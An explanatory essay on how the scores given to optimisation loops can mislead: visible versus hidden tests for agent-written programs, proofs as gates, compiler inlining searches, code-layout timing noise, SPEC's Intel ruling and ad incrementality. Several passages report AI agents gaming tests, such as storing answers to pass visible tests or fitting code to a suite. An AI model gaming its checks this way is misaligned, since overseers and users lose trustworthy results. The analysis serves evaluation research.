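In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, called the code a competent textbook implementation, but found several design choices that seemed intended to pass tests rather than solve the general problem. He doubted that the compiler would work well beyond its test suite. The hidden test results partly contradict him, since it passed more than 97% of the tests that combined features in valid programs. It also compiled several large projects, such as the database PostgreSQL, though not everything Carlini tried.

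### Reward hacking or an unfinished program?

As in their kernel study, Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking. The table of stored answers clearly is reward hacking, but other cases are less clear. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature without sharing information between the parts, so the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate. When they sorted the agents' programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, and disconnected features and missed edge cases were much more common.

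An imperfect program would have a gap even if the agent hadn't exploited the visible tests. Suppose every feature works alone, and any two features work together with a probability of 95%, independently of the other pairs. A test that combines four features involves six pairs, so the program passes it with a probability of 0.95⁶, or about 74%, which leaves a gap of 26 points. A human programmer's half-finished program might have a similar gap. *SpecBench* doesn't include such a comparison, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from optimising for the visible tests.

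The change in the hidden score during a search is more informative. If both scores rise but the visible one rises faster, the program is improving even though the gap is growing, and the company should let the agent continue. If the hidden score falls, as it did from 43% to zero when the search selected the table, further optimisation is harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it, but the gap can widen whether the hidden score is rising or falling.

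Whether a program is unfinished or exploits the tests affects the remedy, but not the decision to release it. An unfinished program may need more informative tests, a better model or more work, while an exploit calls for tests whose answers the agent can't store. Either way, a database that fails 65% of realistic queries is unusable. Zhao and colleagues point out that a program with no gap may still be wrong, because the hidden suite is also finite.

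### Proof as a stronger gate

Tests establish that a program is correct only for the inputs someone tried, but formal verification can cover every input. Someone writes the required behaviour as a precise mathematical statement, called a specification, and then proves that the program satisfies it. Such proofs used to take experts years, so few companies attempted them.

That changed in 2026, when Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project that Anthropic ran with the company Theorem, described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The team started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned these tests into statements that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or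 failed internal check. Fuzz testing could not have tried all of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points in the libraries and took a few weeks.

The proofs are far too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report in Russian, puts them at about 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes of a billion. A small program called a proof checker examines every step, so nobody needs to read them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject the proof and the agent will have to try again. An agent can fit a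 program to a set of tests, but it can't get an invalid proof past the checker, which makes proof very suitable as a gate for an unattended loop.

Trying to prove a program correct can also reveal its bugs. According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the XML-reading library libexpat that let certain inputs overwrite memory.

A test suite sometimes accepts a wrong program, while a proof gate sometimes rejects a correct one because the agent can't find a proof. EconoTimes notes that Claude failed to find proofs for some programs. In an optimisation loop, a proof gate would therefore reject some good edits. Every edit would also need a proof that covers the new code, which could take much longer than running the tests.

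The guarantee also depends on a model of the computer. The library proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a particular type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover bugs that appear when several parts of a program run at once, or when the hardware malfunctions.

A more serious limitation is that someone must choose what to prove. The library proofs rule out crashes but not wrong answers, so an image library could have such a proof and still return the wrong picture. The booking company could ask its agent to prove any of the following about the search code.

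| Property | A program that has the property |
|---|---|
| It never crashes | One that always shows an empty page |
| It lists hotels in order of price | One that never lists any hotels |
| It lists every available hotel that matches the search, once each, in order of price | A correct search, though it may be slow |
| It gives the same result as the current version for every request | The current version, including its bugs |

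If an agent had to prove only one of the first two properties and was scored on speed, the empty page would win with a valid proof. The last property is enough for an agent that only has to make existing code faster, but not for one that has to add a feature.

A specification can itself be wrong, and tests are one way to check it. In another part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To check the description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the rest were known edge cases.

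Google DeepMind divided the work in a similar way when it verified the code behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes one agent that writes the specification with human guidance and a team of agents that search for proofs on their own. The system accepts a proof only if the checker confirms it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. An error in those 26,000 lines could make a valid proof worthless. They are far easier to check than the proofs, but would still fill about 500 printed pages.

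*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and the choice of assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with this work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But the Signal project fits their description, since the agents found the proofs by themselves but needed people to guide the specification.

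## What counts as an improvement to a compiler?

Few companies need a new C compiler like the one Carlini's agents wrote, but nearly all run software that a compiler produced. Besides translating code, a compiler optimises it, rewriting it to be faster or smaller without changing what it does. A better compiler can therefore improve many programs without anyone editing their source code.

Inlining is a classic optimisation. Suppose the booking site's code has a short function that adds tax to a price. Normally the processor jumps to this function each time the site calculates a price with tax, then jumps back. If the compiler inlines a call, it replaces the call with a copy of the function's instructions, so the processor doesn't have to jump.

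Inlining can make a program smaller or larger. If the function takes up b bytes, each call takes c bytes and the program calls the function from n places, the total is

b + nc bytes without inlining, and nb bytes if the compiler inlines every call and deletes the original.

With b = 40 and c = 5, inlining a function that has only one call shrinks the code from 45 bytes to 40. With 30 calls, the code grows from 190 bytes to 1,200. The copies may also be simpler than the original. For example, if one call always passes a price in euros, the compiler can delete the instructions for other currencies from that copy.

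Inlining usually saves time, but it can also slow a program down by making its code larger. The processor keeps recently used instructions in a small, fast memory called a cache, and it has to wait when the next instruction isn't there. *Improved Basic Block Reordering* (2018) reports that the code of Clang, a widely used compiler, took up 48 megabytes, while the processor's fastest instruction cache held 32 kilobytes. Inlining also gives the compiler more code to process, so programmers wait longer each time they build the program.

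Code size, running time and compile time are different targets, and a change can improve one while making another worse. *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* (2026) tested a compiler setting that adds padding so that jumps fall at better positions in memory on Intel processors. Across 17 cryptographic libraries, the setting made the code 1.4% faster and 1.11% larger on average. An agent would keep this change if it were scored on speed but reject it if it were scored on size.

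A compiler has to decide whether to inline each of the many thousands of calls in a large program. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, so nobody knows a practical method for large programs. Compilers instead use heuristics, rules that make a reasonable decision quickly, such as inlining a function if it is short or if the call is inside a loop that runs many times. Engineers have refined these rules by hand for decades.

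### One system, two scores

In *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Google and Cornell University used AlphaEvolve to write new heuristics for LLVM, the set of compiler tools that includes Clang. When the task was choosing which calls to inline, they scored some runs on size and others on speed. Because the system and task stayed the same, this is one of the best available comparisons of how the choice of score affects a search.

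In each round, a language model rewrites the part of LLVM that decides which function calls to inline. The evaluator rebuilds the compiler, uses it to compile a large program, and measures that program's size or running time. In some runs, the language model leaves the numerical thresholds unset, and a separate tuning program tries different values for them.

Every run in the table competed against LLVM's own heuristic.

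| Score | Language model | Starting policy | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never inline | 5.23% smaller |
| Speed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never inline | 2.4% slower |
| Speed | Gemini 3 Pro | Never inline | No faster |
| Speed | Gemini 3 Pro | Best policy from the Gemini 2.5 Pro speed run | 0.61% faster |

The run optimising for size took a day and a half. With the tuning program switched on, a similar run passed 5% in about five hours. When optimising for speed, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving after 60 rounds, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro had not beaten LLVM after 100 rounds, which took about a week.

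LLVM checks whether inlining a call is legal before it consults the heuristic, so a bad policy can make a program large or slow but not incorrect, assuming the rest of the compiler works. Unlike Carlini, the researchers therefore didn't need a test suite to catch wrong output. Over 65% of the language model's attempts were still invalid when it wrote the whole heuristic, including the thresholds. The figure fell to 13% with the tuning program, which can try many thresholds without new code.

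The winning size policy worked by inlining more than LLVM does. LLVM's rule for small programs is cautious, but the new policy inlined functions with a single call, as in the 45-byte example, and favoured functions that the compiler could simplify after copying. The new policy has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, but LLVM's heuristic also has to handle speed, and Chen and colleagues caution that a policy with both aims might not stay so short.

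The size policy also outperformed LLVM's heuristic on programs that were not used in the search, which ran on one version of an internal Google search application. On four versions of the application from consecutive months, the policy made the program 5.75% to 5.95% smaller than the heuristic did. Across more than ten other production programs, the average reduction was 8.79%. These results make it unlikely that the search merely fitted the policy to one program. Chen and colleagues report no such tests for the speed policy, which they tuned and measured on Clang alone.

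### Why was speed harder to improve?

A size score has no noise, because building the same code twice with the same compiler gives the same number of bytes. The loop can therefore detect even a tiny improvement. Running times vary, and this noise does the most harm late in a search. Noisy timings are easily good enough to distinguish a decent policy from one that never inlines, but they may not be good enough to distinguish two good policies. This is consistent with the speed runs, which recovered from their poor start and then stalled, but Chen and colleagues don't say how noisy their timings were.

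They also describe speed as much slower to measure than size, because the evaluator has to run the program as well as build it. This probably wasn't what held the search back. If every round used all 40 of the settings that the tuning program proposed, the week-long speed search tried about 4,000 candidates and still did worse than the tuned size run, which passed 5% after only 100. Slow measurement could still have mattered by making it impractical to time each candidate repeatedly and average out the noise.

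Measuring speed also requires choosing a program to time, a problem that measuring size largely avoids. Small test programs are quick to run, but they often spend most of their time in a few lines of code, while Google's large programs spread theirs over many functions. A policy could therefore do very well on the small programs and have no effect on the large ones. As a compromise, the researchers timed Clang, which they judged representative and still practical to run. A company that mainly runs a booking site would have to check whether a policy tuned on a compiler suits its own code.

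A rival explanation, which has little to do with the score, is that LLVM's heuristic left much more room for improvement on size than on speed. About two years earlier, Google had trained a neural network to make inlining decisions for size. It saved 8.52% on the same production programs where the new policy saved 8.79%. Most of the available gain was therefore already known, and the agent rediscovered it in a form that is easier to read and maintain.

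The speed runs had a stronger baseline. Both the old and the new versions of Clang used profile-guided optimisation, in which the compiler gets a record of which code ran most often, and ThinLTO, which optimises a program's files together rather than one at a time. With that help, even a mediocre inlining rule may do well, leaving little for a better one to add. Other methods can still speed up such programs. *Improved Basic Block Reordering* reports gains of 2% to 4% from rearranging blocks of code in programs that had already received both kinds of optimisation, but this result doesn't show how much inlining could add.

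Magellan's other results don't settle the matter. In one, the agent decided the order in which values are assigned to registers, the processor's few fastest storage slots, and was again scored on speed. The best policy gave every value the same priority and came within 0.15% of LLVM's intricate rules. Either those rules add very little or the score could not detect what they add. In another, the agent split AI models across many chips and was scored on a calculated cost instead of a measured time. After a week it matched the top entries in a public contest but did not clearly beat them, so a score without noise doesn't guarantee a win.

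The size and speed runs also used different programs, and only the speed runs in the table used the tuning program. A cleaner experiment would be to add random noise to the size score and check whether the search still reached 5%. If it did, noise would be a poor explanation for the trouble with speed.

The seeded run is the most informative result for the bottleneck claim. It used the same kind of score as the failed runs and differed from the previous attempt with Gemini 3 Pro only in its starting policy. If the 0.61% gain is real, a better policy existed and the score was good enough to reward it, so the earlier runs failed because their search didn't find it. But there was only one seeded run, and a gain that small could have another cause.

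### Speed that depends on where code sits in memory

Repeating a measurement removes noise that changes from run to run, but a program can also be consistently fast or slow for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of its code. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, showed how large this effect can be. They set out to measure whether the GCC compiler produces faster programs at its O3 setting than at O2, which applies fewer optimisations. Their measure was

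benefit of O3 = running time with O2 / running time with O3,

so a value above 1 means that O3 helps.

Compilers usually turn each source file into a separate piece, and a linker joins the pieces together. The order of the pieces doesn't affect what the program does. But when perlbench, a test program based on the Perl language, was linked in 33 different orders, the speedup from O3 ranged from 0.92 to 1.10. One researcher could have reported that O3 makes the program 8% slower and another that O3 makes it 10% faster, and both could have repeated their measurements and got the same results.

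Link order affects speed because it changes the address of each instruction. Processors load instructions in fixed-size blocks and use addresses to predict what the program will do next, so moving a piece of code by a few bytes can affect how fast it runs. On a simulated processor, Mytkowicz and colleagues found that one program ran faster whenever a frequently executed loop fit inside a single block. They suspected the same of the real Intel chip but couldn't confirm it because Intel had not published enough detail about the design.

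Environment variables, the text settings that an operating system passes to every program, also affect memory layout, as link order does, because a longer list pushes the program's data to different addresses. Lengthening a variable that perlbench never used changed the speedup of O3 from 0.91 to 1.07. Testing more programs did not solve the problem, since the average speedup over 12 programs still varied by 7% across 66 set-ups. The best link order on one processor was also not the best on another.

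The remedy is to measure in many set-ups and average the results. The researchers combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, for 484 set-ups, and ran perlbench three times in each. On average, O3 sped the program up by a factor of 1.007, with a margin of error of 0.003. That is a gain of less than 1%, and someone who used a single set-up could have measured a gain more than ten times as large, or a slowdown.

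Curtsinger and Berger (2013), in *STABILIZER*, randomised layout more thoroughly. They point out that each build of a program has only one of the possible layouts, however many times it is run. Their tool keeps moving a program's functions and data to new random addresses while it runs, so every run averages over many layouts. When they used it to compare O3 with O2 in LLVM on a standard set of test programs, they could not distinguish the difference from random noise.

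Newer processors still have this problem. *DeTRAP* (2024) reports that running times varied by less than 0.1% from run to run, but changing the layout moved them by 1% or more. Poirier, Rohou and Serrano (2025), in *An Attempt to Catch Up with JIT Compilers*, added never-executed code to a set of JavaScript programs, and on Intel processors from 2022 this alone made some about 5% faster and others about 5% slower. According to *How to benchmark* (2026), two pieces of code that should have been equally fast differed by perhaps 10%. The researchers confirmed that alignment was the cause by building 16 copies of the program with irrelevant differences.

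Some recent tests of coding agents control for the effect of code layout on speed. *Where Does the Performance Go?* (2026) compares OpenAI's Codex with a specialised tool at speeding up programs translated from C to Rust. It starts every function at a memory address that is a multiple of 64 bytes, so that editing one function is less likely to accidentally change the speed of another.

An optimisation loop is especially exposed to this problem because it selects for speed, whatever its source. Almost any edit changes the length of some code and moves whatever comes after it, and a new inlining policy moves nearly everything. Suppose the tuning program proposes 40 equally good policies, each of which gives Clang a different layout, and layout changes Clang's speed with a standard deviation of 0.3%. The fastest of the 40 would appear to gain about 0.65%, slightly more than the 0.61% that Chen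 and colleagues report. Timing the same build again would confirm the gain, because the layout would be the same. Clang would really be faster, but the next change to its source code could undo that.

The 0.61% gain may still be real. Clang is so large that good and bad placements may largely cancel out, and the policy contains sensible ideas, such as inlining a call more readily when the profile shows that it runs often. But Chen and colleagues give no margin of error and don't mention testing other layouts. If layout changed Clang's speed by 1%, detecting a 0.61% gain would take about 42 layouts of each version, according to the sample-size formula.

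A program's memory reads can be counted more consistently than its running time can be measured, but reducing them does not always make the program faster. Poirier and colleagues tried to speed up JavaScript programs by removing memory reads. They removed 1.5% of the reads on average, and more than 10% in several programs, but the programs ran no faster, apparently because the processor was already fetching the data early enough that the extra reads caused no delay. A loop scored on memory reads would have kept the change and counted it as an improvement.

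### A compiler fitted to a benchmark

Human engineers also produce compilers that do better on a test than on other programs. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit group that maintains widely used tests of computer speed. Server makers run its CPU 2017 tests with a compiler of their choice and publish the results, which customers use to compare machines.

In early 2024, SPEC added a warning to results that used certain versions of Intel's compiler. The warning concerns xalancbmk, a test that converts XML documents into other formats. SPEC ruled that the compiler's optimisation for this test relied on advance knowledge of the test's code and data and had "narrow applicability". It kept the old results on its site but said it would not publish new ones that used the optimisation. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*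 reports that the warning applied to more than 2,600 results, mostly for Intel's Sapphire Rapids server chips.

One test out of ten can have a large effect on the overall score. The website Phoronix estimated that the optimisation could raise that score by about 9% in the tests that time a single copy of each program, and by about 4% in those that run many copies at once. SPEC combines its tests with a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten results multiplied together. If only xalancbmk sped up, it would have to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰) to raise the overall score by 9%, and about 1.5 times as fast to raise it by 4%.

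ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a server tested with the older compiler to one with a newer, faster Intel chip and a later compiler without the optimisation. The newer server won nine of the ten tests but did markedly worse on xalancbmk. The comparison also shows that Intel had removed the optimisation before SPEC added the warnings.

TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* quotes Intel as saying that it respected the decision and was "focused on delivering real world workload performance for our customers". Intel did not explain how the optimisation got into the compiler. ServeTheHome's first report noted that SPEC had stopped short of accusing Intel of writing it for the test, so the engineers' intentions remain unknown. Whatever they intended, the result resembles what an optimisation loop would produce if xalancbmk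 were part of its score. Nobody has suggested that the compiled program gave wrong answers, so a correctness gate would not have caught the problem. The speedup was real, but customers running other programs had little reason to expect it.

SPEC already had a rule against this. Its 2020 rules for the tests required optimisations to improve performance for a wider class of programs than the tests, though SPEC acknowledged that the line between a legitimate optimisation and one aimed at the tests is sometimes hard to draw. SPEC tries to draw it more precisely in its rules for CPU 2026, the successor to CPU 2017. These ban "benchmark specials", which are methods tuned so narrowly to a SPEC test that they would not reasonably apply to independently written software. One example is a method that recognises a test by its name.

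A compiler maker can defend a method by showing that it speeds up part of at least one independent, real-world program by more than 1.75%. The test compares the median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten with it off. This makes held-out evaluation part of a competition's rules. A method that falls short isn't automatically banned, which is sensible because a general improvement like Magellan's 0.61% would fail the test if its gain on the independent programs was no larger. But switching an optimisation on or off also changes the program's layout in memory, so a 2% gain across ten runs of each version could come from either the optimisation or the new layout.

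## How would an agent know that an advertisement worked?

An advertiser wants to know an ad's incremental effect, which is the outcome with the ad minus the outcome that would have occurred without it. Nobody can observe this effect for any one person. A company can time the same program with two compilers, but it can't both show a person an ad and withhold it from her. If she sees the ad and then books a hotel, the company can't observe whether she would have booked it anyway.

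The booking company could give an agent that writes its ads any of these scores:

| Score | When the company knows it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per view | Within hours | Whether the person books |
| Attributed bookings, which follow a click on the ad | Within a week or so | Whether the person would have booked anyway |
| Incremental bookings | After an experiment with a great many people | What a booking earns and what the ad costs |
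| Incremental profit | After a larger experiment, because bookings vary in size | Whether the customer comes back |
| Long-run customer value | After months or years | Very little |

Each score is closer to the goal than the one above it, and slower, noisier or harder to observe.

### Attribution and incremental effect

Attribution means crediting a sale to an ad according to some rule. Last-click attribution, a common rule in the industry, credits the ad the customer clicked most recently, if the click came within a set period such as seven days. If the customer clicked no ad in that period, no ad gets credit.

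Suppose the booking company spends $5,000 on each of two ads. Ad A appears when people search for the company by name, and ad B appears to people who have never used the site. For each ad, the company picks 200,000 people and withholds the ad from a random half of them. Random selection makes the two halves alike on average, so the half without the ad shows what the other half would have done if they hadn't been shown it.

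| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings by the 100,000 who saw the ad | 5,000 | 900 |
| Bookings attributed to the ad | 3,000 | 200 |
| Bookings by the 100,000 who did not see it | 4,900 | 600 |
| Incremental bookings | 100 | 300 |

A had 15 times as many attributed bookings as B but caused only a third as many bookings. Most people who typed in the company's name were going to book anyway, and they clicked A's ad because it was at the top of the page. Attribution undercounts B's bookings because some people saw B's ad, didn't click, and booked later. If a booking earns $30 before advertising costs, A lost $2,000 and B made $4,000.

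An agent scored on attributed bookings would move the whole budget from B to A and report success. This is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law, as is rewarding the number of results pages that visitors open.

eBay had ads very much like A. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report a series of large field experiments on the ads that eBay bought next to search results. Ads on searches for eBay's own brand had no measurable short-term benefit. On other searches, the ads did influence new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went on frequent customers, whose purchases the ads did not affect, so the average return was negative. Estimates made without experiments had put the returns several times higher. A little-known website might get a better result, because fewer people would find it without the ads.

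### Can existing data replace an experiment?

According to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019), most firms don't or can't run experiments to measure the effects of their ads, and rely instead on data from the normal course of business. An experiment means withholding ads from people who might have bought something, and advertisers are reluctant to lose those sales.

The simplest substitute is to compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't. In 2008 the president of comScore, a company that sells data to advertisers, called this "straightforward" in the *Harvard Business Review* and reported a 300% improvement among people who had seen the ads. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) uses that article to show how the comparison can mislead. An ad that costs half a cent to show, for a product that earns $30 a sale,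 breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If 1.1% of the people the advertiser targets would have bought anyway, compared with 1% of everyone else, that difference of one person in 1,000 is six times the effect of a break-even ad, and anyone making the simple comparison would credit all of it to the ad.

Analysts try to correct for this by comparing people who are alike in other ways. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested how well this works, using 663 large advertising experiments on Facebook. The median experiment lasted 30 days and covered 7.3 million people. The experiments gave the researchers the right answer, which they expressed as lift:

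lift = extra conversion rate caused by the ads / conversion rate without the ads.

A conversion is whatever action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. The researchers then set the control groups aside and tried to reproduce the experiments' results by comparing people who happened to see the ads with people who happened not to. They had more than 5,000 facts about each person, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own prediction of how the person would respond. One method, matching, compared people with a similar predicted chance of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, also predicted who would convert and corrected for some of the bias that such predictions introduce. The table shows the median lifts.

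| Type of action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding it to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final, such as buying it | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final actions, the better method's median estimate was almost five times too high. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an ad, but it doesn't store some of the details that determine the result. An advertiser would do no better, because it has much less data than Facebook.

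If every estimate were five times too high, an agent could still pick the best ad, because the order would not change. Whether the estimates rank ads correctly therefore matters more to an agent than their size. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023, revised April 2026) provides evidence on this. Across 2,226 experiments on Meta's platforms, last-click attribution had an R² of 0.19 as a predictor of incremental conversions per dollar, so it accounted for only about a fifth of the real differences between campaigns.

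An alternative, PIE, treats each past experiment as one training example. It trains a model to predict a campaign's measured incremental effect from features such as its budget, click rate and last-click sales. The company can then apply the model to campaigns that had no control group. On campaigns left out of the training data, PIE reached an R² of 0.88. Last-click sales alone are a poor measure of a campaign's effect, but they help predict it when the model also has information about the type of campaign.

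PIE needs a lot of experiments. Its R² was 0.37 with 50 experiments in the training data and 0.72 with 400. It also predicts less well for cases unlike those in its training data. When the data contained no travel advertisers, R² for travel advertisers fell by 25 percentage points, which would be a problem for the booking company in particular. R² fell by 21 points for a year missing from the data.

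The gain from PIE also looks smaller when the only question is whether a campaign was worth running. Decisions based on last-click attribution disagreed with the experiments in 12% to 20% of campaigns, and decisions based on PIE disagreed in 8% to 12%. A company that makes a few such decisions a year might accept last-click attribution, but the errors are worse for an agent that makes thousands of choices by the same score, because it will look for whatever the score overrates.

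That is a risk with PIE too. The method assumes that the relationship between a campaign's features and its effect stays stable, and it learned that relationship from campaigns made by people. If an agent found a way to write ads that attract clicks without causing sales, a high click rate would no longer predict sales as it did in the training data. The company would have to run new experiments on the agent's ads to find out whether they caused sales.

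### How many people does an experiment need?

The sample-size formula from the discussion of noisy timings also applies to purchases. If a share p of people buy, the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no result is √(p(1 − p)). To detect a relative lift r, the experiment has to detect a difference of δ = pr. Putting both into the formula gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − p) / (p r²) ≈ 15.7 × (1 − p) / (p r²) for each group.

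With a purchase rate of 1% and a lift of 5%, n is about 620,000.

| Event | Rate | People per group to detect a 5% lift |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 3% | 203,000 |
| Purchase | 1% | 621,000 |
| Purchase of something people rarely buy | 0.1% | 6.3 million |

The booking company would need about 63 million people to test a hundred ads in a night, the pace of Karpathy's agent, if it measured their effect on purchases and used a single control group for all of them. With 100,000 visitors a day, testing one ad would take more than 12 days. Eric Siu expects marketing teams to run 36,500 experiments a year, which would need about 45 billion recipients if they were judged by purchases.

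A 5% lift was the median for final actions in the Facebook experiments, which compared a whole campaign with no campaign. Two headlines for the same ad will usually differ by less, so comparing them takes many more people. An agent using this score has to try bigger changes, such as a new offer or a new audience. Detecting a 20% lift takes about 39,000 people per group.

The experiment with ads A and B was also too small. With 100,000 people in each group, the measured effect of ad A would have a typical random error of about 97 bookings. A single test would give a result below 0 or above 200 bookings about a third of the time.

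Profit is even harder to measure. Lewis and Rao showed this with 25 experiments that large American retailers and financial firms ran on Yahoo, at a total cost of $2.8 million. In their typical retail campaign, based on the medians, the ads cost $0.14 per person and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return on the ads, it needs $0.175 of gross profit per person, or $0.35 in extra sales. Average sales were $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot.

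By the same formula, detecting an effect of $0.35 takes about 720,000 people per group. A test that size can only show whether the ads had any effect. To tell a 10% return from breaking even, the retailer has to detect a difference of less than three cents per person, which takes about 112 million people per group. Lewis and Rao counted how many of the 25 experiments had enough data to answer three questions reliably.

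| Question | Experiments with enough data |
|---|---|
| Did the ads have no effect, or did they at least break even? | 10 |
| Did they break even, or return 50%? | 3 |
| Did they break even, or return 10%? | 0 |

The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. A campaign with a measured return of 20% could have lost 30% or gained 70%. Lewis and Rao caution that returns may be easier to measure for small firms and new products. Spending more per person also helps, because the ads then need a bigger effect to break even, and a bigger effect is easier to detect.

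Advertising is an awkward case for the bottleneck claim. Incremental profit takes one line to define, and few advertisers would dispute it as a score, but an agent lacks enough customers to measure it on. A better definition would not help, and a cleverer agent would help only by proposing fewer and bolder ads.

### When each version reaches different people

Facebook and Google offer advertisers free tools for comparing two ads. These tools randomly divide the audience into people who may see ad A and people who may see ad B. Within each group, however, the platform chooses who sees the ad, and it picks the people most likely to respond to that ad. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call the result divergent delivery.

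They observed it in 2018 while helping the city of Detroit recruit staff. They tested 14 ads on Facebook, which reached 96,150 people in three weeks. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for a patrol officer, though both sets of ads targeted the same audience. A statistician could correct for a difference in gender, because Facebook reports results by gender. But Facebook chooses viewers mostly by traits it doesn't disclose, and nobody outside the company can correct for those.

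Divergent delivery can make the worse ad win. Braun and Schwartz give an example with two types of people, Poets and Quants. Their numbers appear here as extra sales per 10,000 viewers.

| | Effect on Poets | Effect on Quants | Quants among viewers | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Ad B | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

Ad A works better on both types, but B gets the higher average because the platform showed it mostly to Quants, who respond more to either ad. The company sees only the last column. Adding a control group for each ad would make each average a true causal effect for the people who saw that ad, but the averages still wouldn't show which ad is better, because the two audiences contain different mixes of the two types.

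Whether this matters depends on how the company will use the result. If it will run the winning ad on the same platform, with the same system choosing the viewers, 24 against 20 may be the comparison it needs, because it is buying the ad and the audience together. If it wants the better message for posters or its own website, the result favours the wrong ad. An optimisation loop uses the result in both ways, because it runs the winning ad and also bases the next round on it. In this example, it would build on B's wording although A's was better.

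Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that experienced researchers also misread these tests. The booking company can avoid the problem on its own website, where it can assign each visitor to a version at random and nothing else affects who sees which version.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

If the company wants customers who keep coming back, measuring that directly takes a year or more, so the agent would get at most one round of feedback a year. The economist Susan Athey and her co-authors developed the surrogate index to shorten the wait. Gordon and colleagues mention it among methods that use experiments to link short-run metrics to long-run targets.

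The company starts with old customers whose first full year it has already seen. From their records it fits a formula that predicts a year's profit, Y, from their behaviour in the first month, S, such as bookings, cancellations and return visits:

h(s) = the average of Y among customers with S = s.

It then runs an experiment on the new ad for one month, works out h(S) for everyone in it, and estimates the long-run effect as

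average h(S) with the ad − average h(S) without the ad.

The estimate is right only if the ad affects the year's profit entirely through the first-month behaviour in S. This means that among people with the same first-month behaviour, those who saw the ad must bring in the same average profit over the year as those who did not. The relationship between first-month behaviour and the year's profit must also be the same for new customers as it was for the old ones.

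Suppose an ad costs three cents per person and raises the share who book in the first month from 1% to 1.1%. Past customers who booked in their first month were worth $40 over the year, so the index predicts a gain of four cents per person and a profit of one cent. But the ad exaggerated the discounts, and the extra customers never return, so they are worth $15 each. The real gain is 1.5 cents per person, and the company loses money. Adding complaints to S might reveal the problem.

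A search engine's short-run metrics can improve when its results get worse. In 2012, Microsoft researchers reported that a bug in an experiment on Bing, the company's search engine, had given some people very poor results. Those people searched again and clicked on more ads, so searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%. An agent scored on either number would have kept the bug. The researchers recommended tracking how often people come back, since someone who finds an answer quickly needs fewer searches per visit but has more reason to return.

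Google's researchers studied a slower effect they called ads blindness. Putting more ads on a page brings in more money at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. To measure this learning, the researchers showed two groups different ads for a period, then showed both the same ads and compared how often they clicked. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned. The findings, published in 2015, led Google to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages, a change that an agent scored on one week's revenue would not have made.

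### Language models that write ads

Meta has trained a language model to write ads that get more clicks. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) explain that they used clicks as a proxy for purchases because purchases are too rare and therefore too noisy.

Advertisers on Facebook often run several texts with the same picture. Jiang and colleagues took pairs of such ads, marked the ad with the higher click rate in each pair as the winner, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the pairs, as Google Cloud suggests doing with an expert's choices. The resulting reward model scores any text. They then trained a small language model based on Llama 2 to write texts that score highly. They had to add a penalty for length because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

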